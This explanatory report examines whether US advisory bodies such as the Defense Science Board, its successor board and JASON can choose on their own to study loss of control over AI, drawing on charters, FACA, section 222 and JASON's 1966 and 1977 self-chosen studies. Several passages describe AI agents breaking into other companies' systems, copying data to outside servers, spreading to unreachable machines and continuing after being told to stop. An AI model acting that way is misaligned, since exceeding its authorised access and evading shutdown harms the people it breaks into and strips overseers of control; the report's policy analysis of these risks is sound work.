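# Self-Tasking by Government Advisory Bodies on AI Loss of Control

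## What does it mean for an advisory body to task itself?

Self-tasking means an advisory body takes up a question that no agency has assigned to it. Normally an agency, called the sponsor, assigns the question (a "tasking"), pays for the study and receives the report. Government science advisory bodies are groups of experts, many from outside government, who study technical questions for public agencies. In the United States, most work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a law on how agencies set up such groups, run their meetings and keep their records. Some are cleared bodies, whose members may see classified information.

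Loss of control over AI, the state in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, is an obvious candidate for such a study. An advisory body with security clearances could in principle examine government systems and intelligence that academic researchers never see. But someone has to request the study, and the officials who could do so may have reasons not to. How far self-tasking would let the body proceed without them depends on what the term covers, which is more than choosing a topic.

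### One study, from question to report

Usually, a sponsor sets the questions and an advisory body studies them, as in a recent Pentagon study of AI. The Defense Science Board advised the Department of Defense (now the Department of War) for decades. In October 2023, as Inside Defense reported, Heidi Shyu, then under secretary of defense for research and engineering, set up a task force of the board on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content from a prompt. She did so in a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2023). Terms of reference are a sponsor's written instructions for a study. Shyu asked for a review of how the department was using generative AI and listed five matters to consider "at a minimum": which AI technologies suited military use, where they were vulnerable, how to secure them and keep them from causing unintended harm, how they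 could speed up the fielding of new equipment, and how they could make her office more efficient.

The closest item on the list to loss of control is unintended harm. The list was only a minimum, so a determined panel could probably have gone beyond it. But the memo did not require the panel to ask whether the department could still stop a system that had begun to act against instructions.

The task force depended on goodwill for access. Shyu promised it her "full support" in meeting department leaders, and the board's staff could ask the heads of the department's components for documents and time with their people. Members got no access to department networks, not even an email account. The board could store material classified up to top secret and compartmented intelligence, but the office that supplied a document decided how to mark it.

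The panel had at most twelve months, after which it had to present its findings to the full board. The board would discuss them in a public meeting, unless a legal exemption allowed a closed one, and pass the result to the under secretary as sponsor. Neither the panel nor any member could report directly to a federal official. The Defense Science Board's *Reports* page lists a final briefing, dated February 2025, that only holders of a government access card can open. The page has no public summary of the briefing, although the board has posted summaries of many other studies, some on classified subjects. So an outsider cannot tell whether the panel ever discussed loss of control.

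Shyu later ordered a study of whether US forces could keep operating after an adversary used a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2024) for that study had nearly the same clauses on access, networks and reporting, so none of this was specific to AI.

### The four powers inside "self-tasking"

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth approved merging the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board (War Department, 2026). The new board's charter shows how many separate things a sponsor controls.

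Part of self-tasking is choosing the question. Under the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Charter*, filed in February 2026, the board works "in response to specific, written tasks" from the secretary, the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. In practice, according to the board's home page, the under secretary directs the topic of each study. The older Defense Science Board worked the same way, and described its work as tasks "referred to it by formal direction". The new board has a permanent subcommittee whose subject includes "emerging and disruptive technologies", which is broad enough to cover most of AI, but the subcommittee also gives advice only when somebody tasks it.

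Obtaining information is a separate power. A security clearance permits a member to read a secret document but does not require anyone to hand it over. Under both of Shyu's memos, the staff "may request" material, and those requests carry weight because the under secretary backs them. They would lack that backing on a question she had never asked. The clauses also do not extend beyond the department to private AI companies, whose tests and logs hold much of the evidence about how the newest systems behave.

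The new board's charter gives it no separate fund for work of its own choosing, and its support comes through the under secretary's office. The department estimates the board's operating cost at about $7.1 million a year, with roughly $6.6 million for contracts and travel and about $0.5 million for the equivalent of three full-time staff. Members from outside government are unpaid, apart from travel costs and a daily allowance.

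The sponsoring department also controls how the board delivers its answer. The board reports to the secretary or deputy secretary through the under secretary. A department employee, the designated federal officer, calls or approves every meeting, approves every agenda and may adjourn a meeting in the public interest. A subcommittee may give its findings only to the full board, and its members may not brief officials independently, even orally.

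Suppose Congress or the secretary added one sentence to this charter, allowing the board to choose one question a year for itself. The members choose to ask whether the department can reliably shut down the AI agents it has begun to use, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using other software. Their staff ask a military command for its agents' logs, but the command is busy and the under secretary has not signed anything, so it sends no logs. The members want engineers to build a test copy of the system and try to switch it off mid-task, but the contract money is already committed to studies the under secretary requested. They write a paper anyway, from published research. The full board must discuss the paper before it can go further, and the designated federal officer does not find room for it on any of the year's four agendas.

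The board has made full use of its new right to task itself, but any university group could have written its report, and the report is addressed to no one. Access to the logs and the engineers would at least have given the board a finding, but that finding would still have needed a reader with the authority to act on it.

### Loss of control, and what falls short of it

A self-tasked panel would also have to decide what counts as loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define it as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from the limits people have authorised that the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes".

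Both parts of the definition matter. If an agent assigned to tidy a database instead copies the files to an outside server, it has exceeded its limits, which meets the first part. If the operator notices, stops the process and deletes the copies, the action was unauthorised and perhaps serious, but the operator contained it. If the agent has meanwhile installed itself on machines that the operator can neither find nor reach, the second part is met too.

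Misaligned AI, a related but separate idea, is an AI system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The system need not be malicious. One route to misalignment is goal misgeneralisation, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include among seven indicators of possible loss of control. It occurs when a system learns an objective that happens to give good results in training, then pursues it just as competently in a new setting where the results are bad.

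People can keep control of a misaligned system if they notice the problem in time and can still switch the system off. A panel that looked only for misaligned systems would also miss two other ways of losing control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treat malfunction as a second possible trigger and argue that it would remain even if researchers solved misalignment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the idea of a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

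Definitions of loss of control set very different thresholds. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 under which an AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators counts as a loss-of-control scenario. The database agent would meet that definition at its first step. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety research, reserves the term for systems outside human control with no clear path to regaining control.

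Stix and colleagues try to settle this by grading events along two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They end up with three degrees:

| Degree | Harm | Can people contain it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events | Yes, fairly easily |
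| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal, such as human extinction | No |

They derived the scheme from twelve scenarios in the literature, using economic impact as a proxy for both axes, and they say the boundaries are not exact. The scheme is rough, but its middle row is useful because an event can be a national emergency and still be one that people end. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI then moved to contain the break-in. This was an unauthorised action but not a lasting loss of control.

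Tkeshelashvili and colleagues draw a similar line using a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in everyday use, deliberate concealment by AI systems and measurable harm, but corrective measures stop working only at Level 5. An advisory body could therefore have a great deal to report long before anyone had permanently lost control, and it would need to say whether it was reporting warning signs or a permanent loss of control. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions encourage people to raise false alarms over events that fall short of loss of control. One such mistake could badly damage the credibility of an advisory body that nobody had asked to investigate.

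### Why a sponsor might not ask

The entries dated 30 January 2026 on the new Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Current Efforts* page describe two studies that Congress required and the broad remits of two permanent subcommittees. One study covers a missile test site in the Pacific, and the other covers how the department organises its software work. None of the entries mentions loss of control over AI. There are at least three possible explanations for this omission. The sponsor may not know of the risk, may not want the answer, or may regard the matter as another office's job. More than one explanation may apply, and a list of studies cannot show which do, but each calls for a different remedy.

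There is some evidence, now dated, that policymakers simply didn't know about the problem. Members of the Institute for Security and Technology's working group thought that AI companies and researchers were absorbed in the details of loss of control while policymakers lacked a general awareness of what it was. The institute tested this with two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a simulated crisis, and concluded that the gap was real. That was before the summer of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since both reported that their agents broke into other companies' systems. It is hard to believe that a senior defence official has still not heard of the problem. It is more plausible now that an under secretary knows the general worry well but has no idea that a particular agent on a particular network keeps working after its operators tell it to stop.

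If a sponsor has not requested a study simply because it does not know about the issue, advisers only need a way to raise it, such as a right to propose questions or a regular briefing. The sponsor can even keep its veto, because it will presumably agree to the study once someone explains the issue.

A sponsor who does not want the answer to a question will veto it. The science writer Ann Finkbeiner asked government officials about JASON, a self-selecting group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960. They told her that they do not ask JASON unless they really want the answer (Finkbeiner, 2011, *JASON past, present, and future*). They meant this as a compliment to JASON's bluntness, but it also implies that questions with unwelcome answers go to a more polite board or to nobody. This evidence is thin, because the officials would give her only hypothetical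 examples, though it does come from the people who decide what to ask.

The top of the US government has sent mixed signals on AI. President Trump has repeatedly called warnings about the technology a "hoax", according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In October 2026 he put that force, a group of senior officials, in charge of federal AI policy. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, sounded less dismissive in an interview that month. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying "We're not just going to sit around and wait" for AI companies' assurances, though he also argued against a broad slowdown.

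Another of the group's leaders is Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. His office also makes him the sponsor of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, so he directs its topics. He is in an excellent position to ask the board to study loss of control, but an unrequested warning from the board would go through an official who shares responsibility for keeping America ahead in AI. There is no public sign that he has refused such a study, and a president's distaste for a subject does not prove that an under secretary would refuse one.

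A right to propose questions achieves nothing if the sponsor is unwilling. The body needs all four powers, including a second recipient for its report, and the sponsor must not be able to withdraw them. Its members probably also need some security of tenure. The new board's members serve terms of one to four years, but the secretary or deputy secretary renews their appointments annually and may change the membership to suit the work assigned.

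The last possibility is that officials knew of the issue and were willing to raise it, but considered it someone else's responsibility. The board's charter limits it to matters that concern the department's own science and technology. If a commercial AI system escaped its developer's control, a defence official could reasonably say that someone else was responsible, though it is not clear who. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of such events. The Super Intelligence Force has yet to settle the wider question of what part the federal government should play in overseeing AI. It has 120 days to make a recommendation and is also to review how agencies learn of AI failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in mid-October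 that the group had begun work and was telling AI companies to report incidents.

The remedy here is for a law or presidential order to require a named body to examine the subject and a named official to receive its findings. Independence alone would not help, because even a fearless report needs someone whose job is to respond. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027 if the timetable holds. If they lead to an office responsible for the subject, that office could become a sponsor, though it may be as uninformed or unwilling as any other.

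## Does JASON choose its own questions?

A JASON member with a question now usually has to find an agency that will pay for the answer. Members chose their own subjects at least twice, in 1966 and 1977, but in 1966 they were spending money the Pentagon had already set aside for them, and JASON no longer has money of that kind. Still, if any cleared body could decide on its own to study loss of control over AI, one would expect it to be JASON. Its members all hold top-secret clearances, most have university careers to go back to, and JASON is more independent than any board the Pentagon appoints because it selects its own members.

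### How members and sponsors settle on a question

JASON does most of its work in six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. When Finkbeiner described the group in 2011, its 30 to 40 members were answering questions from five to ten government sponsors and had more requests than they could accept. The members could therefore refuse questions, which most advisory boards cannot easily do. But being able to refuse questions only helps if someone has offered the right one.

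JASON and its sponsors negotiate the choice of studies before the summer. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who was about to become JASON's head, told Finkbeiner that he would list each member's expertise as keywords and ask regular sponsors which keywords they needed most. "We work with the sponsor to find the right study," he said.

The procedure in the 1960s was similar, but the members had more say over the topics. Deitchman, who worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, the research centre that then housed JASON, describes it in *An Insider's Account*. Pentagon officials briefed the members at a few meetings during the academic year, and the members used those briefings to decide what to work on. In 1966 they settled the summer's topics at a spring meeting.

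After that, the members have little control over the report. Between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies were classified when Finkbeiner wrote, and the group did not formally track what became of its studies. A sponsor who dislikes a classified report doesn't need to rebut it, because nobody outside will know it exists.

JASON has a reasonable case for working this way. Its members want questions that are well defined, specific, answerable and useful, with no "standing around admiring the problem". They answer with equations and arguments from first principles, and they don't advise on policy. Classified science is done in small, isolated groups that can't send their work out for peer review, so an agency can spend years on a technology that will never work. An outside physicist can catch the mistake if someone asks a precise enough question. JASON found, for example, that making an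 electric rail gun small enough for a tank would take too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon's research office ended the programme. Officials could act on that finding without wondering whether the scientists' politics had shaped it.

The question "Will people lose control of AI?" would fail JASON's test, but a more specific question might pass if someone gave the members an AI agent to examine. For example, they could be asked whether the operators of a supply-ordering agent can still stop it after it has copied its passwords to a second machine. Passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop exercising oversight, probably can't be turned into this kind of question. It is mostly a matter of how organisations behave, and Joyce planned to tell sponsors that JASON was not much use at social science.

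The other constraint is money. "We operate on billable hours," Joyce said, "and our budget is the sum of what we're doing."

### The nuclear study of 1966

The best-documented case of JASON members choosing their own question began with a remark at a party. The physicist Freeman Dyson (2003) recalled in *What is JASON?* that in about the spring of 1966, he and others heard a high-ranking officer with access to President Johnson suggest that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time" in Vietnam, to keep the other side guessing. Dyson couldn't tell whether the officer was joking, so he and three other members, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and S. Courtenay Wright, decided to do a study in case the officer was serious.

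Dyson had told the story a little differently in a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*. He named the speaker as Maxwell Taylor, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who was advising Johnson, and quoted the remark as "Wouldn't it be fun to drop a nuke once in a while". He said all four authors had heard it. In *What is JASON?*, Weinberg remembered no party, only a rumour during a summer study that someone in the Pentagon or the White House was pushing for nuclear weapons. The exact words are probably lost, but both men remembered acting on loose talk, and neither mentioned a request.

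Weinberg was appalled by the idea. He thought nuclear weapons would make the war more destructive, set a terrible precedent, do little to help win it and invite nuclear attacks on American bases. He admitted that this was an immediate reaction with no analysis behind it, and said, "So we decided to do the analysis, and write a report."

In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) asked whether the United States would gain any military advantage by using small nuclear weapons on the battlefield. They noted that most experts already thought it would not, but only on intuition. They set their own limits, counting only military targets in the war zone and leaving out attacks on the civilian economy of North Vietnam or China. They also left out ethics on purpose. Weinberg, a co-author, explained that moral arguments would have cast doubt on their impartiality,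 and that readers would think themselves just as able to make ethical judgments.

Bridges, airfields and missile sites made good targets for nuclear weapons, but soldiers were hard to find because they moved in small groups under forest cover. In one exercise that Dyson and colleagues cite, a reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties without picking up a single target. Large nuclear weapons could block a jungle trail by flattening the trees across it, but "a tree can only be blown down once". Dyson and colleagues guessed that 50,000 men could cut through a substantial part of the fallen forest in a month or two, and the trunks would then shelter them from the next bomb. Replacing the whole bombing campaign against the North's supply routes would have taken about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year.

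Earlier war games had made the weapons look better than this. Dyson and colleagues attributed the difference to players committing large forces to intense battles within a few days, which put many troops in the open. They estimated that over a longer period the enemy would withdraw into the forest and the games would end in stalemate.

The second half of the study considered nuclear attacks on American forces, which were crowded into 14 bases containing about 70 target areas. If the Soviet Union supplied the enemy with weapons, about a hundred ten-kiloton bombs, delivered together from the edges of the bases, would essentially destroy America's ability to fight in Vietnam. Even a few would cause very heavy casualties. The study noted that guerrillas elsewhere might then want such weapons too, and that a handful of bombs could close the Panama Canal. Although it sought to avoid politics, it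 concluded that the political effects of using nuclear weapons first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

The study took four men a total of three months' work. They called nearly all their conclusions tentative and asked for experts to investigate further.

Weinberg wrote that the analysis was honest but that its conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning", and that he wouldn't have helped if he had expected different ones. This is a real problem with self-tasking, because people volunteer to study what already worries them. An official who receives an unrequested warning therefore has some reason to suspect that the conclusion came before the analysis. Dyson and colleagues' best defence was to show their numbers and assumptions, so that a sceptic could at least look for mistakes.

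### Who asked for it, and who paid?

Probably nobody in government asked for the nuclear study, but the Pentagon knew about it and paid for it. The main evidence on both points comes from Deitchman, who had just finished two years at the Pentagon and was giving JASON technical support that summer.

By his account, the nuclear study was one of three. The bombing of North Vietnam troubled members, and they wanted to help find a way out. Through George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, they asked Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, whether he would welcome a study, and he agreed. One group examined whether the bombing was working, another designed a barrier against infiltration from the North, and Dyson's group studied nuclear weapons. Deitchman had often heard military planners talk of using "a few nukes" to close the mountain passes into Laos, so he thought McNamara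 or his assistant secretary John McNaughton might have raised the nuclear question in those early talks.

That would make it a requested study, or nearly so. But Deitchman presented this as a guess, and he joined only after the plan had taken shape. He also warned that memory becomes unreliable after nearly 40 years, and his own account illustrates this. He said he was not involved in the work of Dyson's group, yet their report thanks him by name for "very substantial help". Dyson and Weinberg knew better than he did why they had started. When an interviewer suggested that the scientists had pushed the topic onto the list themselves, Deitchman accepted that McNamara would have agreed to it anyway. He said of the summer's work, "In a sense it was all 'autonomous.'"

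The Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, set aside money each year for all of JASON's work, and the members chose topics within that budget. They still had to check their choices with the Pentagon, because someone had to authorise the secret briefings they needed. Deitchman never knew the Pentagon to turn down a topic in those years.

So the members had something close to all four powers involved in self-tasking. They picked the question and could pay for the work from the block of money. The Institute for Defense Analyses and RAND, another research centre, shared their staff's knowledge, and the members could read secret reports of earlier war games. They could also reach the secretary of defense. The department could have stopped them at several points, but as far as anyone remembers, it didn't try.

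### What became of the warning

The people involved disagree about whether the study did any good. Dyson recalled no official reaction: "It disappeared from sight and we went on to other things." Weinberg never learned whether it had any effect, or even whether anyone had seriously considered using the weapons.

Deitchman was more hopeful. He returned to the Pentagon that autumn, heard no more talk of nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and concluded that the study "had the desired effect". Levi likewise wrote in *JASON's Tactical Lessons* that policymakers shelved the option after the report, but conceded that nobody knows how seriously they had considered it.

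Talk of using nuclear weapons stopped after the study, but it is hard to show that the study was the reason. Deitchman attended the meeting with McNamara and couldn't remember anyone discussing the nuclear study there. McNamara said that he had read the report, skipped the briefing and asked mainly about the barrier. Harold Lewis, who chaired JASON at the time, remembered the occasion as just a lunch. The talk also didn't stop for good. Deitchman's interviewer reminded him that in February 1968 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had asked for nuclear options to relieve the besieged base at Khe Sanh. At most, the study gave a strong argument to any opponent of nuclear use who read it.

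McNamara decided to try the barrier, even though the members told him it had about a one in twenty chance of working, because it gave him something new to do when the bombing was failing. (Dyson later insisted that the barrier was the work of a separate group that had borrowed JASON's name.) The nuclear study, by contrast, only advised against an action that McNamara may never have intended to take. A warning about loss of control might get more attention if it came with something an official could do immediately, such as a test to run before putting an agent on a network.

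The report's contents were secret but its title was not, so colleagues in Europe saw Dyson's name on what looked like a plan for nuclear war. He could not tell them that it argued against using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon released most of the text only in 2002, after a Freedom of Information Act request. Even then, Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* began by reporting that the US government had studied the idea, which makes a study prompted by the authors' own alarm sound like official planning.

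### Carbon dioxide, without a sponsor

In 1977 members again chose their own subject, this time one much further from the Pentagon's usual business. According to *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010), several members had become interested in climate, and that spring a group of them held a two-day meeting at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald and the physicist Henry Abarbanel led the research that followed. Nierenberg and colleagues write, citing Finkbeiner's book on JASON, that the first climate study "had no sponsor".

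The Department of Energy did not open until that October, so it cannot have given the members the idea. It may well have supported the work later. Finkbeiner lists early climate models among the subjects JASON took up for its new sponsors of the 1970s, which included the department. Nierenberg and colleagues don't explain who paid for the members' time before then. Their paper is also not impartial, because it answers critics of William Nierenberg, a member of the climate group who later chaired a national report on the subject. But the dispute is about the later report, so they had no obvious reason to invent an unsponsored 1977 study.

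The members built a simple climate model and estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the world by 2 to 3°C, with about 10°C at the poles and only 0.7°C at the equator. They did not recommend any action, writing that the uncertainties were so great that "now is not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions". Climate specialists thought the model too crude.

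MacDonald was less cautious when writing for himself. In a 1979 Washington Post article, he opposed President Carter's plan to subsidise synthetic fuels made from coal and shale, because they would produce still more carbon dioxide. According to Nierenberg and colleagues, the article was noticed by Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whom the West German chancellor had recently warned about the same problem. Ribicoff asked the president of the National Academy of Sciences for guidance. The chairman of the National Research Council, the academy's working arm, then called the meteorologist Jule Charney, who put together a study group that summer.

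MacDonald gave a more personal account in his interview for the American Institute of Physics, *Gordon MacDonald* (1994). He said that Rafe Pomerance, an environmental lobbyist, called him after reading a short report he had written in 1978. They spent days going over the science, then briefed as many people in Washington as they could reach. MacDonald testified before Ribicoff's committee, and he attributed the invitation partly to Pomerance being the senator's cousin.

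These accounts can both be true. In each, JASON's work reached Charney through a member who lobbied, rather than through a sponsor passing a report to higher officials. JASON therefore helped to cause the Charney report, but there is little sign that it supplied the report's conclusions. Charney's group made its own assessment, asked how well anyone could estimate the effects of rising carbon dioxide, and found no overlooked process that would make the warming negligible. Nierenberg and colleagues give the two reports together much of the credit for the 1980 law in which Congress called for a full academy study.

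MacDonald could argue in a newspaper and before a Senate committee because the climate studies were unclassified, whereas Weinberg had to wait decades to explain what he had written about Vietnam because it was secret. The great advantage of having a cleared body examine AI is that it can see secret systems, but the more its findings depend on them, the less its members can say publicly if the sponsor ignores the report. A self-chosen study might do better to start from public evidence and keep anything secret in a separate annex.

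### What section 222 gives JASON

By the end of 2019 Congress had decided to put JASON's position into law. The Pentagon had that spring cancelled the competition for JASON's next contract and offered a single study instead, with no arrangement for other agencies to commission their own, as the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported. The response was section 222 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2020, the yearly defence policy law. The U.S. Congress' *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019) has two main subsections, the first on advice and the second on contracts for studies:

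| Provision | What Congress required or allowed |
| --- | --- |
| (a)(1) | The secretary of defense must seek to engage JASON's members for continuing advice on science, technology and national security |
| (a)(2) | The secretary must seek to make them available to any other federal agency that asks |
| (b)(1)–(3) | The department must seek, within 120 days, an arrangement for JASON to do studies; it may be a contract, a grant or another form |
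| (b)(4) | The department may agree to cover overhead; other national security agencies may commission studies; an agency that engages JASON must pay the full cost of its study |
| (b)(5) | The department may not end the arrangement until 180 days after it has notified the defence committees and sent them a report on the consequences |
| (b)(6) | By 1 March each year the secretary must send those committees a summary of spending and studies |

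The opening paragraph gives "methods to defeat existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security" as an example of JASON's subjects. Congress did not define either kind of threat, but an AI system that people could no longer stop would fit both if it were dangerous enough. "Methods to defeat" suits a study of how to shut down a runaway AI agent better than a study of whether the Pentagon's own agents are safe. The second study would still be allowed, because the threats are only one example within the wider field of science, technology and national security.

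It is difficult to read the same paragraph as giving JASON a right to choose its own questions, although Congress asked there for advice "on an ongoing basis" and did not say that JASON must wait for a question. The difficulty comes from the second subsection, which covers the studies themselves. JASON's studies are to meet "mission requirements and agency needs", and the payment rule applies to "a Federal agency that engages JASON to perform a study", so no agency has to pay for a study unless it engages JASON. The overhead money goes to the organisation that supports the group. It might cover a room and an afternoon's discussion of AI, but nothing in the section sets aside money for members to spend the summer on a question of their own.

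A study need not cost much. Finkbeiner reports that members were paid $850 a day in 2004. At that rate, the three months of labour in the 1966 nuclear study would have cost roughly $55,000, before overhead and any testing. Section 222 contains no fund to cover even a study of that size.

The protection against termination is also limited. The 180 days and the report to Congress make it slow and embarrassing for the department to end the arrangement, but they don't oblige anyone to order a study. An unfriendly department could keep the contract in force and request no studies from JASON, or none about AI. It is also debatable whether letting a contract expire counts as terminating the arrangement, which matters because the trouble in 2019 came when an old contract was about to expire.

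Section 222 does offer a choice of sponsors. The U.S. Congress' *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* says the negotiators expected one agreement to cover many studies and to be open to other federal agencies. If the Pentagon won't ask about loss of control, the Department of Energy or an intelligence agency can. A member who wants the study needs only one of them to agree. That is much better than depending on a single under secretary, but still far from not needing a sponsor.

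### The contract in 2026

JASON works under a government contract held by a support organisation, which also arranges its meetings, travel and security. That organisation has been MITRE, a non-profit company that works for the government, since February 2021. Defense Daily described MITRE's contract as a way to order individual studies. The Pentagon committed no money when it signed the contract, and funding came with each study.

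The contract was nearing its end in 2026. The department moved the deadline for new orders from 31 March to 27 August, according to HigherGov, a contract-tracking service. It also raised the contract's spending limit, as GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026) reports. In March the department ordered another year of programme support from MITRE, listed in HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078*, so the administrative work should continue into early 2027 whoever wins the next contract.

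The search for a successor began in May. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) gives organisations until 3 June to express interest. According to the notice reproduced by G2Xchange, the department planned to limit the competition to research centres affiliated with universities or funded by the federal government, citing "the need for unbiased research". MITRE runs several federally funded centres, so it could still be eligible. These listings name no winner.

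A new contractor would probably have little effect on who chooses the questions. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* describes the existing work as helping JASON deliver independent research "through sponsor tasking", so the independence lies in how members answer the questions sponsors set.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether JASON's members suggested any of its studies since 2020. Many of the reports are secret, and the yearly summary for Congress has to list the studies but not who first suggested them. An agency's name on the cover doesn't prove that the idea came from the agency, because under Joyce's way of working a member could easily suggest a study to a sponsor over the winter and receive it back in the spring as an official request. This may be JASON's most practical way to start a study of AI, but it works only if the sponsor is willing to make the request.

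## What does a standing statutory mandate add?

A standing mandate is a lasting duty or power, set in law, to examine a subject without a new request. A body with one would not need, as JASON's members do, to find a willing sponsor for each question. Congress has given one Pentagon board such a power in a single sentence, which lets any member raise a question and probably also strengthens the board's claim to information. The provision did not protect members from dismissal. One secretary of defense removed nearly all of them in 2021, and another dismissed the Pentagon's advisers in 2025.

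### What FACA fixes and what it leaves open

Most advisory bodies have no such sentence and work under FACA's ordinary rules. Congress passed FACA in 1972 after finding that nobody had adequately reviewed whether many existing committees were needed. The law is now a chapter of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. It covers almost any panel that an agency sets up or uses to get advice, except committees created by the National Academy of Sciences and groups made up entirely of federal employees. The committees it covers are meant to be "advisory only", leaving decisions to officials.

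Under the U.S. Code, an advisory committee may not meet or take any action until it has filed a charter. The charter must state the committee's objectives and scope, its duties, the official it reports to, the agency that supports it and its estimated yearly cost. An agency's committee files its charter with the agency's head and the congressional committees that oversee the agency, so Congress can at least see what a board may study. But the board doesn't write its own charter. The Department of Defense (2007), in an instruction on managing its advisory committees, gave that job to one of its own officials.

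The designated federal officer's control over meetings also comes from FACA. A friendly under secretary could not waive that control for the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, but he could tell the officer to approve whatever the members proposed. A committee that advises the president has a little more freedom, because the officer must approve its meetings but not its agendas. Its members could bring up loss of control at any meeting, though the officer could still adjourn the meeting.

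None of these rules requires a committee to wait for an assignment. An agency could write a charter that covered the risks of advanced AI and let the members choose their own studies within it. The requirement for a specific written task comes from the Pentagon, which could drop it without asking Congress.

FACA also lets interested outsiders attend a committee's meetings, appear before it or send it written statements, subject to reasonable rules. Under the Federal Register's *Renewal of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), which renewed the Air Force's scientific board, the federal officer will pass written statements on to the members. So a researcher who has watched an AI agent evade a shutdown command can put the evidence in front of that board without any sponsor's consent. The members can't start a study in response, but one of them might mention the evidence to somebody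 who can.

The right to attend and take part ends when an agency closes a meeting, and meetings about secret systems are usually closed. In *Objectivity Of DOD's Senior Scientific Advisory Committees Can Be Better Assured* (1983), Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed meetings of the Pentagon's scientific boards. Army and Air Force panels had announced 42 of these meetings, and 39 of the 42 were closed because their agendas included classified matters.

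Some intelligence committees are exempt from FACA. According to the U.S. Code, the law does not apply to committees that the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve sets up or uses. The Director of National Intelligence can exempt a committee of that office after deciding that it cannot comply for national security reasons. Congress can also exempt a committee in the law that creates it, as it did for the National Security Agency's Emerging Technologies Board. Judging only by its name, that board would be a natural place for a secret study of AI.

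A committee exempt from FACA needs no federal officer to approve its agenda. It also needs no charter on file with Congress, so fewer people outside the agency would know if its director had told the committee to avoid AI. The exemption removes FACA's procedures but doesn't give members a right to choose their questions, so that right would have to come from another source.

JASON may be outside the Pentagon's committee rules for a different reason. The 2007 instruction exempted groups that a contractor or private organisation had created and that no federal employee managed or controlled. JASON looks somewhat like such a group, since it picks its own members and a contractor arranges its meetings. If the exemption covers JASON, its members don't need an officer's permission to talk about AI, but section 222 still gives them no money to study it.

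### Who picks the topics at the Pentagon

The Defense Science Board began with something closer to a standing mandate. According to its *History of the DSB*, the board grew out of a recommendation by the Hoover Commission, which reviewed the organisation of government in the 1950s. The commission wanted a standing committee of scientists that would "canvass periodically the needs and opportunities presented by new scientific knowledge" for radically new weapons. These scientists would not have had to wait for a question, but they would have been looking for promising weapons, and a committee that looks for opportunities can easily overlook dangers.

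By 1983 the board took its assignments from the secretary of defense, the under secretary for research or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to GAO, the subject had to be of great interest to those officials. Each panel had a sponsoring official who came from the office its advice would affect and who helped choose its members. Under the same arrangement, an office running a fleet of AI agents would help choose the people who judged whether it could stop them.

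Any Army official or group could ask the Army Science Board for a study, but an assistant secretary had to approve the request. The Air Force gave its scientists more say. A five-member steering committee, which included the Scientific Advisory Board's chairman and vice chairman, approved requests to the board. Small groups of board members who advised particular commands could also recommend subjects for the board to investigate.

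By 2022, the formal rules no longer provided for that influence. Under its charter from that year, the Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board studied topics that the Air Force secretary considered critical. All its work had to follow written terms of reference approved by the secretary or the Pentagon's two most senior officials. Two of its five permanent subcommittees were to include AI experts, but both gave advice only "when tasked". The board had a budget of about $841,000 a year and fewer than two full-time staff, so it could probably have done a desk study but few experiments.

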